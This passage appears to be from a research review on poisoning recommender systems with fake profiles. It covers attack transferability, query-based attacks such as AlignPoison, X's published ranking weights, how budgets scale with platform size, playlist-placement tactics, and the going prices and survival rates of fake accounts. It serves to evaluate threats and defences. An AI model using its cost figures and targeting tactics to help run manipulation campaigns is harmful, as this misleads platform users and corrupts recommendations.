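White-box attackers can calculate a fake rating's effect directly from the model's settings and learned vectors. Grey-box attackers may know that the platform uses matrix factorization, but they have to guess the settings and train their own copy. In the miniature from the first section, where the penalty λ was 1, one extra star for film T from a single fake profile raised Ana's predicted rating by 0.7. T's only raters are Dev, with the vector (1, 2), and the fake profile, with (2, 1), so Li and colleagues' formula puts the effect on Ana's prediction at (5λ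 + 9) / ((λ + 1)(λ + 9)). The extra star would add only 0.40 with a λ of 5, and 0.95 with a λ of 0.1. An attacker who guesses λ wrongly will misjudge the size of the effect but still move the prediction in the right direction. Missing data caused a larger error, since ten ratings that the attacker couldn't see cut the effect to 0.09.

Black-box attackers don't know which algorithm to copy, so they pick one and use it as a surrogate. Write θₛ for the surrogate and θᵥ for the platform's own model, which researchers call the victim:

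The attacker chooses F to maximize R(θₛ(F)).

The platform experiences R(θᵥ(F)).

If the same F scores well on both, the attack "transfers". Attacks can transfer because different recommenders rely on similar patterns. The fake profiles in the miniature rate films A and B exactly as Ana does, so a nearest-neighbour system would also match them to her and raise its prediction for T.

The knowledge of the model that these labels describe overlaps with knowledge of the data. A model's learned vectors are a compressed copy of the rating matrix, so white-box attackers know a lot about people's tastes even if they have never seen the matrix. Grey-box attackers who have the whole matrix can train a close copy of the model, so they may lose little by not seeing the original.

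### Two criticisms of earlier attacks

*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) found two faults in earlier papers on optimized attacks, which had not solved the two-level problem precisely and had assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge.

The attacks are imprecise in how they estimate the effect of changing one fake rating. Li and colleagues' formula holds all the user vectors fixed, but in a real training run they also change, which shifts the item vectors again. Tang and colleagues write that earlier studies completely ignored the model's response to the fake data. That is slightly unfair to Li and colleagues, who captured part of that response.

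Their own method treats training as a series of small adjustments and traces the effect of a fake rating back through every one. This takes a lot of memory and computing time, so they also tried tracing only the last few adjustments. On an artificial dataset with 900 genuine and 100 fake users, the target item's HR@10 was 0.568 when they traced all 100 adjustments and 0.368 when they traced only the last five.

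Some published attacks were therefore weaker than they could have been, and their results understate the worst case. A reviewer should be wary when a new attack beats only these older ones. However, greater precision did not always help. With a second surrogate, a neural network called ItemAE, tracing every adjustment did not give the best result on the artificial data. On real data, tracing some of them was mostly no better than a shortcut that traced none.

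The criticism about perfect knowledge is that earlier researchers designed and tested fake profiles on the same model. This criticism overlooks Fang and colleagues' black-box test, but such tests were rare, and Tang and colleagues ran a much broader one.

### How well attacks transferred between models

The experiment used Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins by 13,100 users at 14,000 venues. For each surrogate, Tang and colleagues created 131 fake profiles, a fake-user fraction of 1 percent, and added them to the genuine data. They then trained each victim from scratch on the combined data. They counted a hit when any of five target venues appeared in a user's top 50.

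The table shows results for their best surrogate, a matrix factorization model called WRMF. Popular targets come from the top 5 percent of venues by number of check-ins, and unpopular ones from the bottom half.

| Victim | Popular targets, HR@50 before and after | Gain | Unpopular targets, HR@50 before and after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (same type as the surrogate) | 0.1014 → 0.1405 | 0.0391 | 0.0005 → 0.0183 | 0.0178 |
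| ItemAE (neural network) | 0.1043 → 0.1268 | 0.0225 | 0.0005 → 0.0139 | 0.0134 |
| NCF (matrix factorization plus a neural network) | 0.1177 → 0.1254 | 0.0077 | 0.0018 → 0.0175 | 0.0157 |
| Mult-VAE (neural network) | 0.0957 → 0.1682 | 0.0725 | 0.0025 → 0.0114 | 0.0089 |
| CML (recommends the items closest to a user) | 0.1159 → 0.1595 | 0.0436 | 0.0019 → 0.0174 | 0.0155 |
| ItemCF (compares items' audiences, no vectors) | 0.1498 → 0.2554 | 0.1056 | 0.0069 → 0.0194 | 0.0125 |

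The attack raised the hit ratio in every case. With popular targets, it did more damage to three of the unfamiliar models than to the type it was designed on. It gained about 1,380 people against ItemCF, more than two and a half times the gain against WRMF, even though ItemCF works quite differently. Against NCF, it gained only about 100. The victim model's sensitivity seems to matter at least as much as whether the attacker guessed its type.

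Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote. Measured by the number of people reached, this holds for five of the six victim models, all except NCF.

The figures are for the surrogate that transferred best. A matrix factorization surrogate trained with Li and colleagues' method did much worse in most cases, and a real attacker might not know in advance which to choose. The better surrogate also used both a different training method and a more precise calculation, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The random attack worked against some victims but not others, and its results appear only in a chart, so it is hard to say how much the optimization added.

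An attacker who doesn't know the model may also fail to hide the fake profiles. When Tang and colleagues plotted users by their WRMF vectors, the fake profiles did not form an obvious group, but they looked suspicious in the same plot for Mult-VAE. An attacker can check whether fake profiles blend in on the surrogate, but not on a model they cannot inspect.

### Why benchmarks make transfer look easy

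In this experiment, Tang and colleagues trained the surrogates and victims on the same check-ins, after removing every user and venue with fewer than 15. The attacker therefore knew exactly which users the victim would learn from. A real platform may drop inactive accounts, merge duplicates or give recent behaviour more weight, and an outsider would not know these rules.

Before the attack, all the models except ItemCF were also about equally accurate, finding between 28.6 and 29.1 percent of the check-ins held back for testing. This doesn't prove that they made similar recommendations, but models that fit the same data equally well probably make similar predictions for many users.

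A better test would train the surrogate and the victim on data from different periods or samples, cleaned by different rules. A study that changes only the algorithm shows that an attack can work when the victim's algorithm differs from the surrogate's, which is a narrower claim than "black-box" suggests.

In the benchmarks, the victim is a single model, and its ranking is what the user sees. Many deployed systems have several stages. The documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May describes how the social network builds its "For You" feed:

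1. One source supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches all of X for posts whose vectors match the user's.
2. Ten filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or from blocked accounts, among others.
3. A large neural network predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking, replying to or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
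4. Further rules lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.
5. Two last filters remove spam, violent posts and repeated branches of the same conversation. A separate component inserts ads.

The first stage searches for posts by multiplying a user vector by a post vector, much as matrix factorization does. A benchmark that measures whether an item reaches the top 50 of 14,000 is therefore better evidence about this stage than about the finished feed. For example, if an attack gets a post into the candidate list for 10 percent of users, the ranking network places it high enough for a fifth of them, and the filters remove it for half of those, the post reaches 1 percent of users.

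This invented calculation may be too reassuring, because the search and the ranking network both learn from people's behaviour and the same fake profiles could mislead both. None of the studies described so far tested an attack on a full pipeline, so they don't show how much the extra stages reduce the damage.

The gap between benchmarks and practice may also be shrinking. Some companies now use generative recommenders, which replace the separate stages with one model. Examples include OneRec, which recommends short videos, and MTGR, which the Chinese delivery company Meituan uses.

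### Attackers who can query the recommender

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks a recommender of this kind. The recommender gives each item a short code and uses the codes in a user's history to generate the next item's code piece by piece, as a language model generates text.

The attacker wants the target item to appear after a popular "trigger" item. In one example from Amazon data, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal clamp. For a test history containing cutting oil, an angle gauge and the caliper, the attack moved the clamp from outside the top 50 recommendations to first place.

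The attacker has no access to the model's parameters, the item codes, real users' histories or full popularity statistics. They can see the catalogue and submit any history to the recommender. The results show which items the system recommends often and which histories lead it to recommend the trigger. AlignPoison uses both to choose which items come before the trigger and the target in the fake profiles. The attacker therefore uses queries instead of the matrix and the surrogate.

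The table compares AlignPoison with a version that fills the same positions with random items and needs no queries. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in how often the target appears in the top ten. Zhang, Duan and colleagues measured this only on histories that end with the trigger, so the figures are not hit ratios over all users.

| Dataset | Fake share of all histories | Random items, no queries | AlignPoison | Random as a share of AlignPoison |
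|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial products | 0.5% | 19.9 | 36.7 | 54% |
| Amazon industrial products | 1% | 43.3 | 52.4 | 83% |
| Amazon office products | 0.5% | 15.0 | 21.5 | 70% |
| Amazon office products | 1% | 33.5 | 33.9 | 99% |
| MicroLens short videos | 0.5% | 11.3 | 23.2 | 49% |
| MicroLens short videos | 1% | 9.8 | 23.0 | 43% |

Queries roughly doubled the effect on the video data but added almost nothing in one of the office tests. The trigger mattered more, since at 1 percent, random profiles that included the target but no trigger produced rises of just 0.1, 0.0 and 1.3 points. An attacker can choose a trigger from a public bestseller list, so much of the danger in these results doesn't require query access. The random attack on MicroLens was slightly weaker with twice as many fake profiles, which suggests that differences of a point or two may be noise.

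A standard detector, set to flag 1 percent of genuine users, caught at most 1.2 percent of AlignPoison's fake profiles, which is about what chance would produce.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues call this setting realistic, but they don't name a live service that accepts such queries, and they acknowledge that attacks with less access need more study. Shops and video apps use the history they have stored for each account, so ordinary visitors cannot submit an invented one. In X's code, for example, the server looks up a user's past behaviour itself when it returns posts for that user.

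To test another history, an attacker would have to open an account and perform the interactions in it. This is slow, and it adds interactions to the data before the real attack begins. The resulting recommendations are also harder to interpret, because X's server also uses other information, such as the topics a user follows and the posts it has already shown them.

Some services come closer to allowing such queries. A shop's list of related products resembles the answer to a query with a one-item history. A site that personalizes its pages for logged-out visitors lets anyone build a short history by browsing. Companies that sell recommendation software may accept much more flexible queries, but usually only from the business that owns the data, so an attacker would need an insider or a stolen password.

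Where such queries are possible, limiting their number may not weaken the attack much. On the video data with 0.5 percent fake profiles, 100 queries produced a rise of 22.5 points, compared with 23.2 for the full search. Even 20 queries produced a rise of 18.4 points, well above the random version's 11.3. A reviewer should therefore first ask whether an outsider could submit such a query at all, and then how many they could submit.

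### What platforms publish about their systems

Attackers may not need to guess the model's design, because some platforms describe it. X has disclosed more than most. Its first code release, in 2023, included the relative value of different actions, with a reply worth 27 retweets. But the code lacked key parameters, the trained model and the data, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University.

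In January 2026 X published the code for its new system. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that X had left out the weights for each action "for security reasons", along with the trained model and any information about its training data. The code also reveals less than before. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that preferences once visible in the code are now inside the trained model.

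X has since filled some of these gaps. The May release added a pipeline that anyone can run, a small trained version of the model, and software that classifies posts and detects spam. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in August X published the code that affects a post's visibility. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) found that this release included the working weights, in which copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it.

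An attacker could use the small model as a surrogate supplied by the platform. They might be able to give it invented histories, much as AlignPoison's attacker does with the live system. It is unclear how closely the small model's outputs match the full model's.

Published weights also go out of date. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, a commentator who follows the code, lists five successive values for the "not interested" weight, from −43.2 in August to −55.72 late in the year. Mick also found that the public version of the ranking code was missing one switch, so he could not tell whether a new rule was active.

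An attacker can't work out how many people a post will reach from the weights alone, even if they are up to date. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* warns against reading this as two to four times the reach. In the current system, the weights apply to predicted actions, not to the likes a post has already received, so the attacker has to change what the model predicts other people will do. Those predictions depend on what the model has learned from those people's behaviour.

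Other platforms describe their designs in engineering papers. Zhang, Duan and colleagues based their test system on a published description of OneRec and built it with a small, freely available language model. Outsiders can evidently learn enough from such papers to build a similar recommender. They still lack the company's trained model and its users' histories, and the company may have changed its system since publishing the paper.

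Researchers can therefore reasonably assume that a determined attacker knows the general design of a large platform's recommender. For X, the attacker may also know much of the ranking formula. If researchers assume that the attacker has the full trained model too, they need to explain how the attacker got it, for example through a leak or an insider.

### Does the design or the data matter more?

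Knowing the training data probably matters more to an attacker than knowing the model's design. An attacker with the data can train a surrogate, and Tang and colleagues found that attacks developed on a surrogate can do considerable damage even when its design differs from the target's. An attacker who knows only the design has no data to train a surrogate on. The design is also easier to obtain, because companies publish descriptions of their systems but keep most records of their users' behaviour private.

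The evidence for this ranking is indirect. Tang and colleagues' attacker had all the data, while the attacker in Huang and colleagues' partial-data test knew the structure of the victim's network. AlignPoison's attacker had neither the full data nor the network's structure, but could learn something about both from the same queries. A direct comparison would test all four combinations of full or partial data and a known or unknown model, with the same number of fake profiles in each, and include a random attack as a baseline.

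There is fairly good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the exact model when the target is a benchmark recommender, but hardly any evidence either way for multi-stage systems with private data, like X's.

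## Converting a percentage of fake users into a number of accounts

Most poisoning studies give the attacker's budget as a percentage of users rather than as a number of accounts. Multiplying that percentage by the number of genuine users gives the number of fake accounts the attack would take.

| Dataset or platform | Genuine users | 0.05% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | fewer than 1 | 9 | 47 |
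| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3 | 60 | 302 |
| Netflix Prize | about 480,000 | 240 | 4,800 | 24,000 |
| Platform of one million | 1,000,000 | 500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Platform of one billion | 1,000,000,000 | 500,000 | 10 million | 50 million |

One patient person could run the 60 accounts that make up 1 percent of MovieLens 1M, but running ten million would be a huge operation at any price per account. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the one-million row to argue that earlier attacks are hard to carry out, and they propose an attack that they say has an effect with 0.05 percent fake users.

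The conversions in the table are valid only if an attack that needs 1 percent fake users in a small dataset also needs 1 percent on a large platform. Whether it does depends on how the recommender learns.

### Which users to count

The studies measure fake users as a percentage of the users in the training data, but companies usually publish a different number. Registered accounts include people who left years ago, and monthly active users include people who browse but leave too little behaviour to learn from. If a hypothetical platform had 5 million users in its training data, 20 million monthly active users and 50 million registered accounts, one percent of the training users would be 50,000 accounts, compared with 200,000 for active users and 500,000 for registered accounts.

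Research datasets are also much smaller than the platforms they come from. McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews'23* contains reviews by 54.5 million people, of whom 10.3 million reviewed books and 4.6 million reviewed arts and crafts products. Researchers often reduce such data to a "5-core", in which every remaining user and item has at least five reviews. In an earlier version, UC San Diego's *Amazon Review Data (2018)*, the 5-core keeps 53 percent of the book ratings but only 17 percent of the arts and crafts ratings. It keeps an even smaller share of the people, because it drops those who reviewed least. The 4.6 million arts and crafts reviewers in the 2023 data left 9 million ratings, so at most 1.1 million of them can have left five or more.

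Mao and colleagues filtered their Amazon data in a similar way and ended up with 21,965 users for books. They calculated their 0.05 percent budget from only half of these users, which came to five fake profiles, and kept the other half to test whether the attack transfers to a larger dataset. In a model trained on all 21,965, five profiles are 0.023 percent. By comparison, 0.05 percent of all 10.3 million book reviewers would be about 5,150 profiles. This comparison is rough because they may have used an older version of the data, and they seem to have taken a small sample as well as filtering it.

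A filter on a live platform would apply to fake profiles too. If the platform trains only on accounts with at least five interactions, a fake profile with fewer has no influence.

### With star ratings, only the item's raters count

Consider matrix factorization on star ratings, and hold the user vectors fixed. Film T's vector, v, appears in only two parts of the training loss: the errors on T's known ratings and the penalty on the length of v. Training therefore chooses v to

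minimize Σ (rating − u · v)² + λ × (squared length of v)

where the sum runs over the people who rated T, and u is each rater's vector. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

v = (λI + S)⁻¹ × Σ (rating × u)

S is the same matrix as in the first section, built from the vectors of everyone who rated T. *Parallel Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems* (Yu, Hsieh and colleagues, 2013) gives the equivalent formula for a user's vector. The condition that Li and colleagues use for items also sums over only the item's genuine and fake raters. Someone who never rated T adds nothing to either sum, so the number of users on the platform does not appear in the formula.

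Suppose 20 genuine users with Ana's taste, (2, 1), have given T two stars, and λ is 1. The model predicts 2.0 for Ana. Ten fake profiles with the same vector then give T five stars. They supply a third of its ratings, and Ana's prediction rises to 3.0, close to the average of all 30 ratings. Ten accounts are 1 percent of a platform with 1,000 users and 0.000001 percent of one with a billion, but Ana's prediction rises by the same amount on both. If 2,000 of these genuine users had rated T instead of 20, the ten fake profiles would raise her prediction by less than 0.02.

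The tastes of the genuine raters matter as well as their number. If the 20 had Cleo's taste, (1, 2), instead of Ana's, the ten fake profiles would raise Ana's prediction from 1.6 to 4.8. The fake profiles would still supply a third of the ratings, but they would be the only raters who share her taste. This calculation agrees with an experiment by Shams and Leith, who found in *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023) that items with few ratings from the targeted group of users were especially vulnerable.

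Shams and Leith (2023), in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders*, also measured how quickly an item's vector becomes harder to shift as it gains ratings. They added genuine ratings in blocks to an unrated film in MovieLens 100K. After roughly 100 ratings, each new block shifted the film's vector much less than earlier blocks had.

Platform size could still matter indirectly if items on larger platforms have more ratings. This is presumably true of bestsellers, but the average number of ratings per item on Amazon has not risen as the platform has grown, according to the McAuley Lab's figures for successive versions of its dataset.

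| Data up to | Reviewers | Reviews per item | 1% of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.6 million | 14 | 66,000 |
| 2014 | 21.1 million | 8 | 211,000 |
| 2018 | 43.5 million | 15 | 435,000 |
| 2023 | 54.5 million | 12 | 545,000 |

In ten years the number of reviewers grew eightfold, so a 1 percent attack would use eight times as many accounts. The catalogue grew even faster, so the average item still had about as many reviews for an attacker to outweigh. By comparison, the average film in MovieLens 1M has about 270 ratings. A fixed percentage therefore overstates how many accounts an attacker would need to target a typical product on a large shop whose recommender learns from ratings.

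### With clicks and watch time, platform size returns

A model of implicit feedback cannot ignore the people who did nothing. If it learned only from the films people watched, it could fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, therefore include every pair of user and item. The model tries to give a pair the score 1 if the person watched the item and 0 if not, and each pair has a weight, c:

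v = (λI + Σ over all users of c u uᵀ)⁻¹ × (Σ over people who watched of c u)

Here u uᵀ is each user's small square matrix from the first section. Hu and colleagues set c to 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the person watched the whole item, so one full viewing has a weight of 41. Not watching has a weight of 1, which is a weak signal from one person, but on a large platform almost everyone sends it.

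In the simplest case, all users have the same taste, so each user vector is the number 1, and λ is small enough to ignore. The item's score is 41k / (41k + n), where k is the number of users who watched it and n is the number who did not. On a platform with 6,040 genuine users, 20 of whom watched the item, ten fake profiles that also watch it raise the score from 0.12 to 0.17. On a platform with one million genuine users and the same 20 viewers, ten fake profiles raise it from 0.0008 to 0.0012. Reaching 0.17 there would take almost 5,000 fake profiles, because the number of viewers has to grow in proportion to the number of users.

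In practice engineers tune the weight on inaction, which offsets some of the growth. Rendle, Zhang and colleagues tuned a model of this kind on four datasets in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021). In their version an interaction pulls the score towards 1 with a weight of 1, and every user pulls it towards 0 with a smaller weight. They advise using a lower weight on inaction for emptier matrices. The last two columns below continue the one-taste example by estimating how many fake profiles would lift an item with 20 genuine interactions to an arbitrary score of 0.1.

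| Dataset | Users | Tuned weight | Users × weight | Fake profiles needed | As a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 0.3 | 1,812 | 190 | 3.1% |
| Pinterest | 55,187 | 0.007 | 386 | 23 | 0.04% |
| MovieLens 20M | 136,677 | 0.1 | 13,668 | 1,500 | 1.1% |
| Million Song Dataset | 571,355 | 0.02 | 11,427 | 1,250 | 0.2% |

The Million Song Dataset has 95 times as many users as MovieLens 1M but needs only about seven times as many fake profiles. Pinterest has nine times as many users as MovieLens 1M but needs fewer fake profiles. Real users have varied tastes, so these counts are not predictions for actual attacks, but they show that neither a fixed percentage nor a fixed count carries over from one dataset to another.

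The weight given to inaction can also vary by item, and *Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) proposes setting it by popularity. If a platform gave it less weight for obscure items, real users' inaction would do less to offset fake profiles' interactions with those items.

Some experimental evidence suggests that large size alone does not protect a recommender. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) reports that small, deliberate changes to a trained model's parameters did more damage when the dataset was larger or sparser. The experiment did not add fake profiles, so it does not show how many accounts an attack needs. But the paper cites an earlier study of fake profiles that also found sparser datasets to be more vulnerable.

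### Outranking the other items

Raising the target item's predicted rating produces no hits until the item enters someone's top K. In the example with 20 genuine raters who share Ana's taste, ten fake profiles raised her predicted rating for T to 3.0, but her first recommendation was still film D, with a predicted rating of 4. Forty fake profiles would raise T to 3.99 and still produce no hits at K = 1. A forty-first would raise it just above 4 and make T the first recommendation for every user with Ana's taste who hasn't seen it and has no better option than D. A study that tests only one budget can therefore miss how abruptly an attack starts to work.

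A target item competes with more items in a larger catalogue, and Aiolli and colleagues cite an earlier cost-benefit study that found attacks cost more when more items are available. The cost may rise slowly, though. If item scores followed a bell curve, the tenth-best of MovieLens 1M's 3,706 films would be about 2.8 standard deviations above average. The tenth-best of the 48 million items in the 2023 Amazon data would be about 5.1 standard deviations above average, less than twice as far, even though the catalogue is 13,000 times as large.

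### Music fans who reorder their playlists

An attacker can also look for places where the threshold is low. The best demonstration comes from a study of genuine users, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024). It simulates fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song by a little-known artist. Each fan adds the song to a playlist and changes nothing else.

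The recommender was a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer has used for all its customers. It takes the start of a playlist and suggests songs to follow. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained it on playlists from a public set of one million that Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. They randomly chose between 10 and 20,000 of these (0.001 to 2 percent of the total) to represent the fans' playlists. They tested the model on 10,000 playlists not used in training.

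They measured success by amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of training playlists that contain it. An amplification of 1 means the song appears in recommendations at the same rate as in the training data.

The new song's position in the playlist mattered a great deal. Small groups did best by placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Close to half of the songs in the dataset appear only once, so the model has few other examples of what should follow them. One placement can then supply most of the evidence, much as ten fake ratings can dominate an item with 20 genuine ones. The table compares this method with random placement and converts amplification into a number of test playlists.

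| Playlists changed | Amplification, after the rarest song | Test playlists reached, of 10,000 | Amplification, random position | Test playlists reached, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.02%) | 22.8 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 16.4 | 164 | 3.4 | 34 |
| 2,000 (0.2%) | 10.7 | 215 | 4.3 | 86 |

The 16.4 in the middle row had a standard deviation of 7.4 across runs. The highest amplification was about 25, or 40 times that of an average song with as many appearances in the training data. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's introduction links this peak to as few as 60 playlists, but their results section links it to 0.025 percent, or about 250 playlists. The difference matters when citing the study as proof that tiny groups can succeed. Even with 250 playlists, an amplification of 25 means that the song reached only 0.6 percent of test playlists. For larger groups, placing the song just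 before the most common songs in the group's playlists worked better, with an amplification of about 10 when the group held 2 percent of the data.

Amplification can also be read as the number of playlists reached per playlist changed. Huang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens 1M, described earlier, reached 50 more people with 302 fake profiles, or about 0.2 people per profile. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, but the gap between their results shows that a percentage of fake users is little help in judging what each account contributes.

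The fans needed to know which songs were rare, but not the full rating matrix or the model's parameters. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested using play counts collected from Spotify's website in 2024 to estimate popularity in the much older training data. With these estimates, a group with 1 percent of the playlists kept over 85 percent of the amplification it had with exact figures, and a group with 0.1 percent kept about half.

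These results don't transfer directly to fake accounts. The fans' playlists were already in the training data, so nobody had to create an account or invent a history. Each playlist reflects real taste except for one song, which leaves little for a detector of fake profiles to find. The model's accuracy also barely changed, so an operator who watched only accuracy would probably miss the campaign. Attackers who use fake profiles can choose every item, but they have to make the whole profile look plausible.

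Fans face a different limit, because someone has to recruit them and persuade them all to follow the same rule. The simulation drew its members at random from all users, whereas one artist's fans probably have similar tastes and overlapping playlists. It also assumed that each person has one playlist. A real streaming account can hold many, so 250 playlists might belong to far fewer people. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that an individual who controls many playlists could misuse the same methods. The study did not include a test on a live service.

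### Choosing the unit for a budget

For an attack that promotes one item through ratings, the most informative unit is the fake share of that item's interactions, preferably among users with the taste the attacker is targeting. The four datasets in Mao and colleagues' study show how poorly a percentage of users can indicate that share. All the budgets below are nominally 0.05 percent of users. The last column assumes that every fake profile includes the target item and that this item has an average number of genuine interactions.

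| Dataset | Fake profiles | Share of all users | Interactions per item | Fake share of the item's interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon arts and crafts | 4 | 0.021% | 5 | 45% |
| Amazon books | 5 | 0.023% | 8 | 38% |
| Steam games | 7 | 0.022% | 34 | 17% |
| MovieLens 1M | 1 | 0.017% | 233 | 0.4% |

The budgets are almost identical as percentages of users, but the fake share of an average item's interactions differs by a factor of about 100. Mao and colleagues' default targets were more popular than three-quarters of the catalogue, so the true shares were probably lower. They also attacked models of implicit feedback, for which this share is not enough on its own. A study of such a model should also report the number of genuine users and the weight the model gives to the absence of an interaction.

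Whether an attack is feasible should be judged by the number of accounts it needs, because the attacker has to obtain and run each one. The count should come with the number of interactions per account, since a hundred profiles with five ratings each take much less work than a hundred that rate the whole catalogue.

A percentage of users works for comparing attacks on the same dataset. It also makes sense for attacks that sabotage the whole system, because the fake data competes with all the real data, not just the data for one item. It can be a reasonable guide for implicit feedback too, if the platform gives inaction the same weight as it grows.

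A reviewer can usually work out the number of fake accounts from a paper's dataset statistics, but the target item's interaction count is often harder to find. It is worth asking the researchers for that count, because without it a reviewer can't tell whether a "1 percent" attack overcame the influence of a few genuine users or of thousands.

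## Pricing the accounts and counting how many survive platform controls

An attacker who needs 10,000 fake accounts, or 1 percent of a platform with a million users, has to get each one past the sign-up checks and keep it active until the model trains on its interactions. Poisoning studies rarely estimate the cost of either step. Research on spam and political manipulation, which depend on the same kinds of fake accounts, offers better figures.

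### What a phone verification costs

Most large platforms verify new users by texting them a code. Vendors in a grey market sell these codes to people who want to open accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one such verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers identified seventeen vendors and concentrated on the ten with the most traffic. The index uses prices from four of them at a time and keeps the others in reserve.

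The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The left half averages over countries and the right half over platforms.

| Platform | Price | Country | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | Russia | $0.08 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 | UK | $0.10 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 | US | $0.26 |
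| Amazon | $0.12 | Australia | $3.24 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | Japan | $4.93 |

Prices are low partly because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the cost of the card from popular services and make a profit on the rest. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buying one requires photo identification. WhatsApp accounts are expensive because other users can see an account's phone number, so a buyer needs a number from the right country.

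On most other platforms, an attacker can register an account in a country where registering is cheap and use it elsewhere. The worldwide average price therefore overstates what a careful buyer would pay, unless the platform requires local phone numbers. If a Japanese shop accepted only Japanese numbers, an attacker would pay about 60 times the Russian price.

The listed price also covers only an attempt, which may fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 percent of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. Much of the difference depended on the type of phone number. Many platforms recognize and block cheap virtual numbers, which businesses buy by the thousand, but find it much harder to distinguish a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If the buyer has to pay for failures too, a ten-cent verification comes to 48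 cents per working account with the first provider and 11 cents with the second.

### What €252 bought on seven platforms

A verified account is useful only until the platform acts against it. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, measured how long that takes. Their employer, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, has run versions of this experiment since 2019. Between September and November 2025, the team published 126 non-political posts from its own 28 fake accounts and paid ten commercial sellers for engagement with the posts. About 30,000 accounts delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares.

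The report gives the total price as €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction. It gives the same total for a separate test with paid advertisements, whose two parts cost €130 and €121, so one of the two totals may be a mistake. The engagement would still be very cheap at several times that price.

The researchers tried to open accounts by hand and, on most platforms, also with a program that could receive text and email codes. They checked which of the sellers' accounts still existed five weeks after the purchase, and monitored the engagement for four weeks.

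| Platform | Automated sign-up | Price of a ready-made account | Sellers' accounts removed | Engagement still visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Suspended at once | €0.086 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | Worked, with an extra puzzle to solve | €0.008 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | Worked | €0.072 | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| X | Worked, with an extra puzzle to solve | €0.013 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | Worked | €0.067 | 55% | 56% |
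| VKontakte | Not achieved, since sign-up needs the mobile app | €0.715 | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | Suspended at once | €0.116 | 55% | 100% |

TikTok has two figures because the report gives one in its text and another in its table. Manual sign-up produced a slightly different ranking. Facebook blocked the new accounts, YouTube asked for another phone check, TikTok temporarily restricted registration by mobile, and Bluesky presented no obstacles. The sample was only four accounts per platform, though, and platforms often change their checks.

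The platforms removed an average of 50 percent of the sellers' accounts, compared with 13 percent in 2024. This average gives each platform equal weight, and the rates for individual platforms ranged from 4 to 96 percent. A study that takes its survival rate from an older round of the experiment, or from a different platform, could be wrong by a large factor.

Removing an account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted 96 percent of the accounts but left 70 percent of the engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted over half of the accounts but none of the engagement. TikTok removed more of the engagement than of the accounts. The effect on a recommender depends on whether the fake interactions are still in the training data, which outsiders can't observe. A platform could hide a like from the public and still train on it, or keep displaying a like that it excludes from training.

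Account prices can also be a poor guide to the price of fake engagement. On X, an account cost less than two cents, but a standard package of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers cost €12.08, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The same package cost €1.73 on Instagram, where accounts were also very cheap. One plausible explanation is that sellers on X have to keep replacing accounts, since X removed 82 percent of them and Instagram only 22 percent.

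### Renting engagement and controlling a profile

The buyers in this experiment paid for likes and comments on their own posts, and the sellers chose the 30,000 accounts that supplied them. The buyers never controlled these accounts. Each account averaged about three of the purchased interactions, and the rest of its activity was for other customers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and commercial offers, and some political content.

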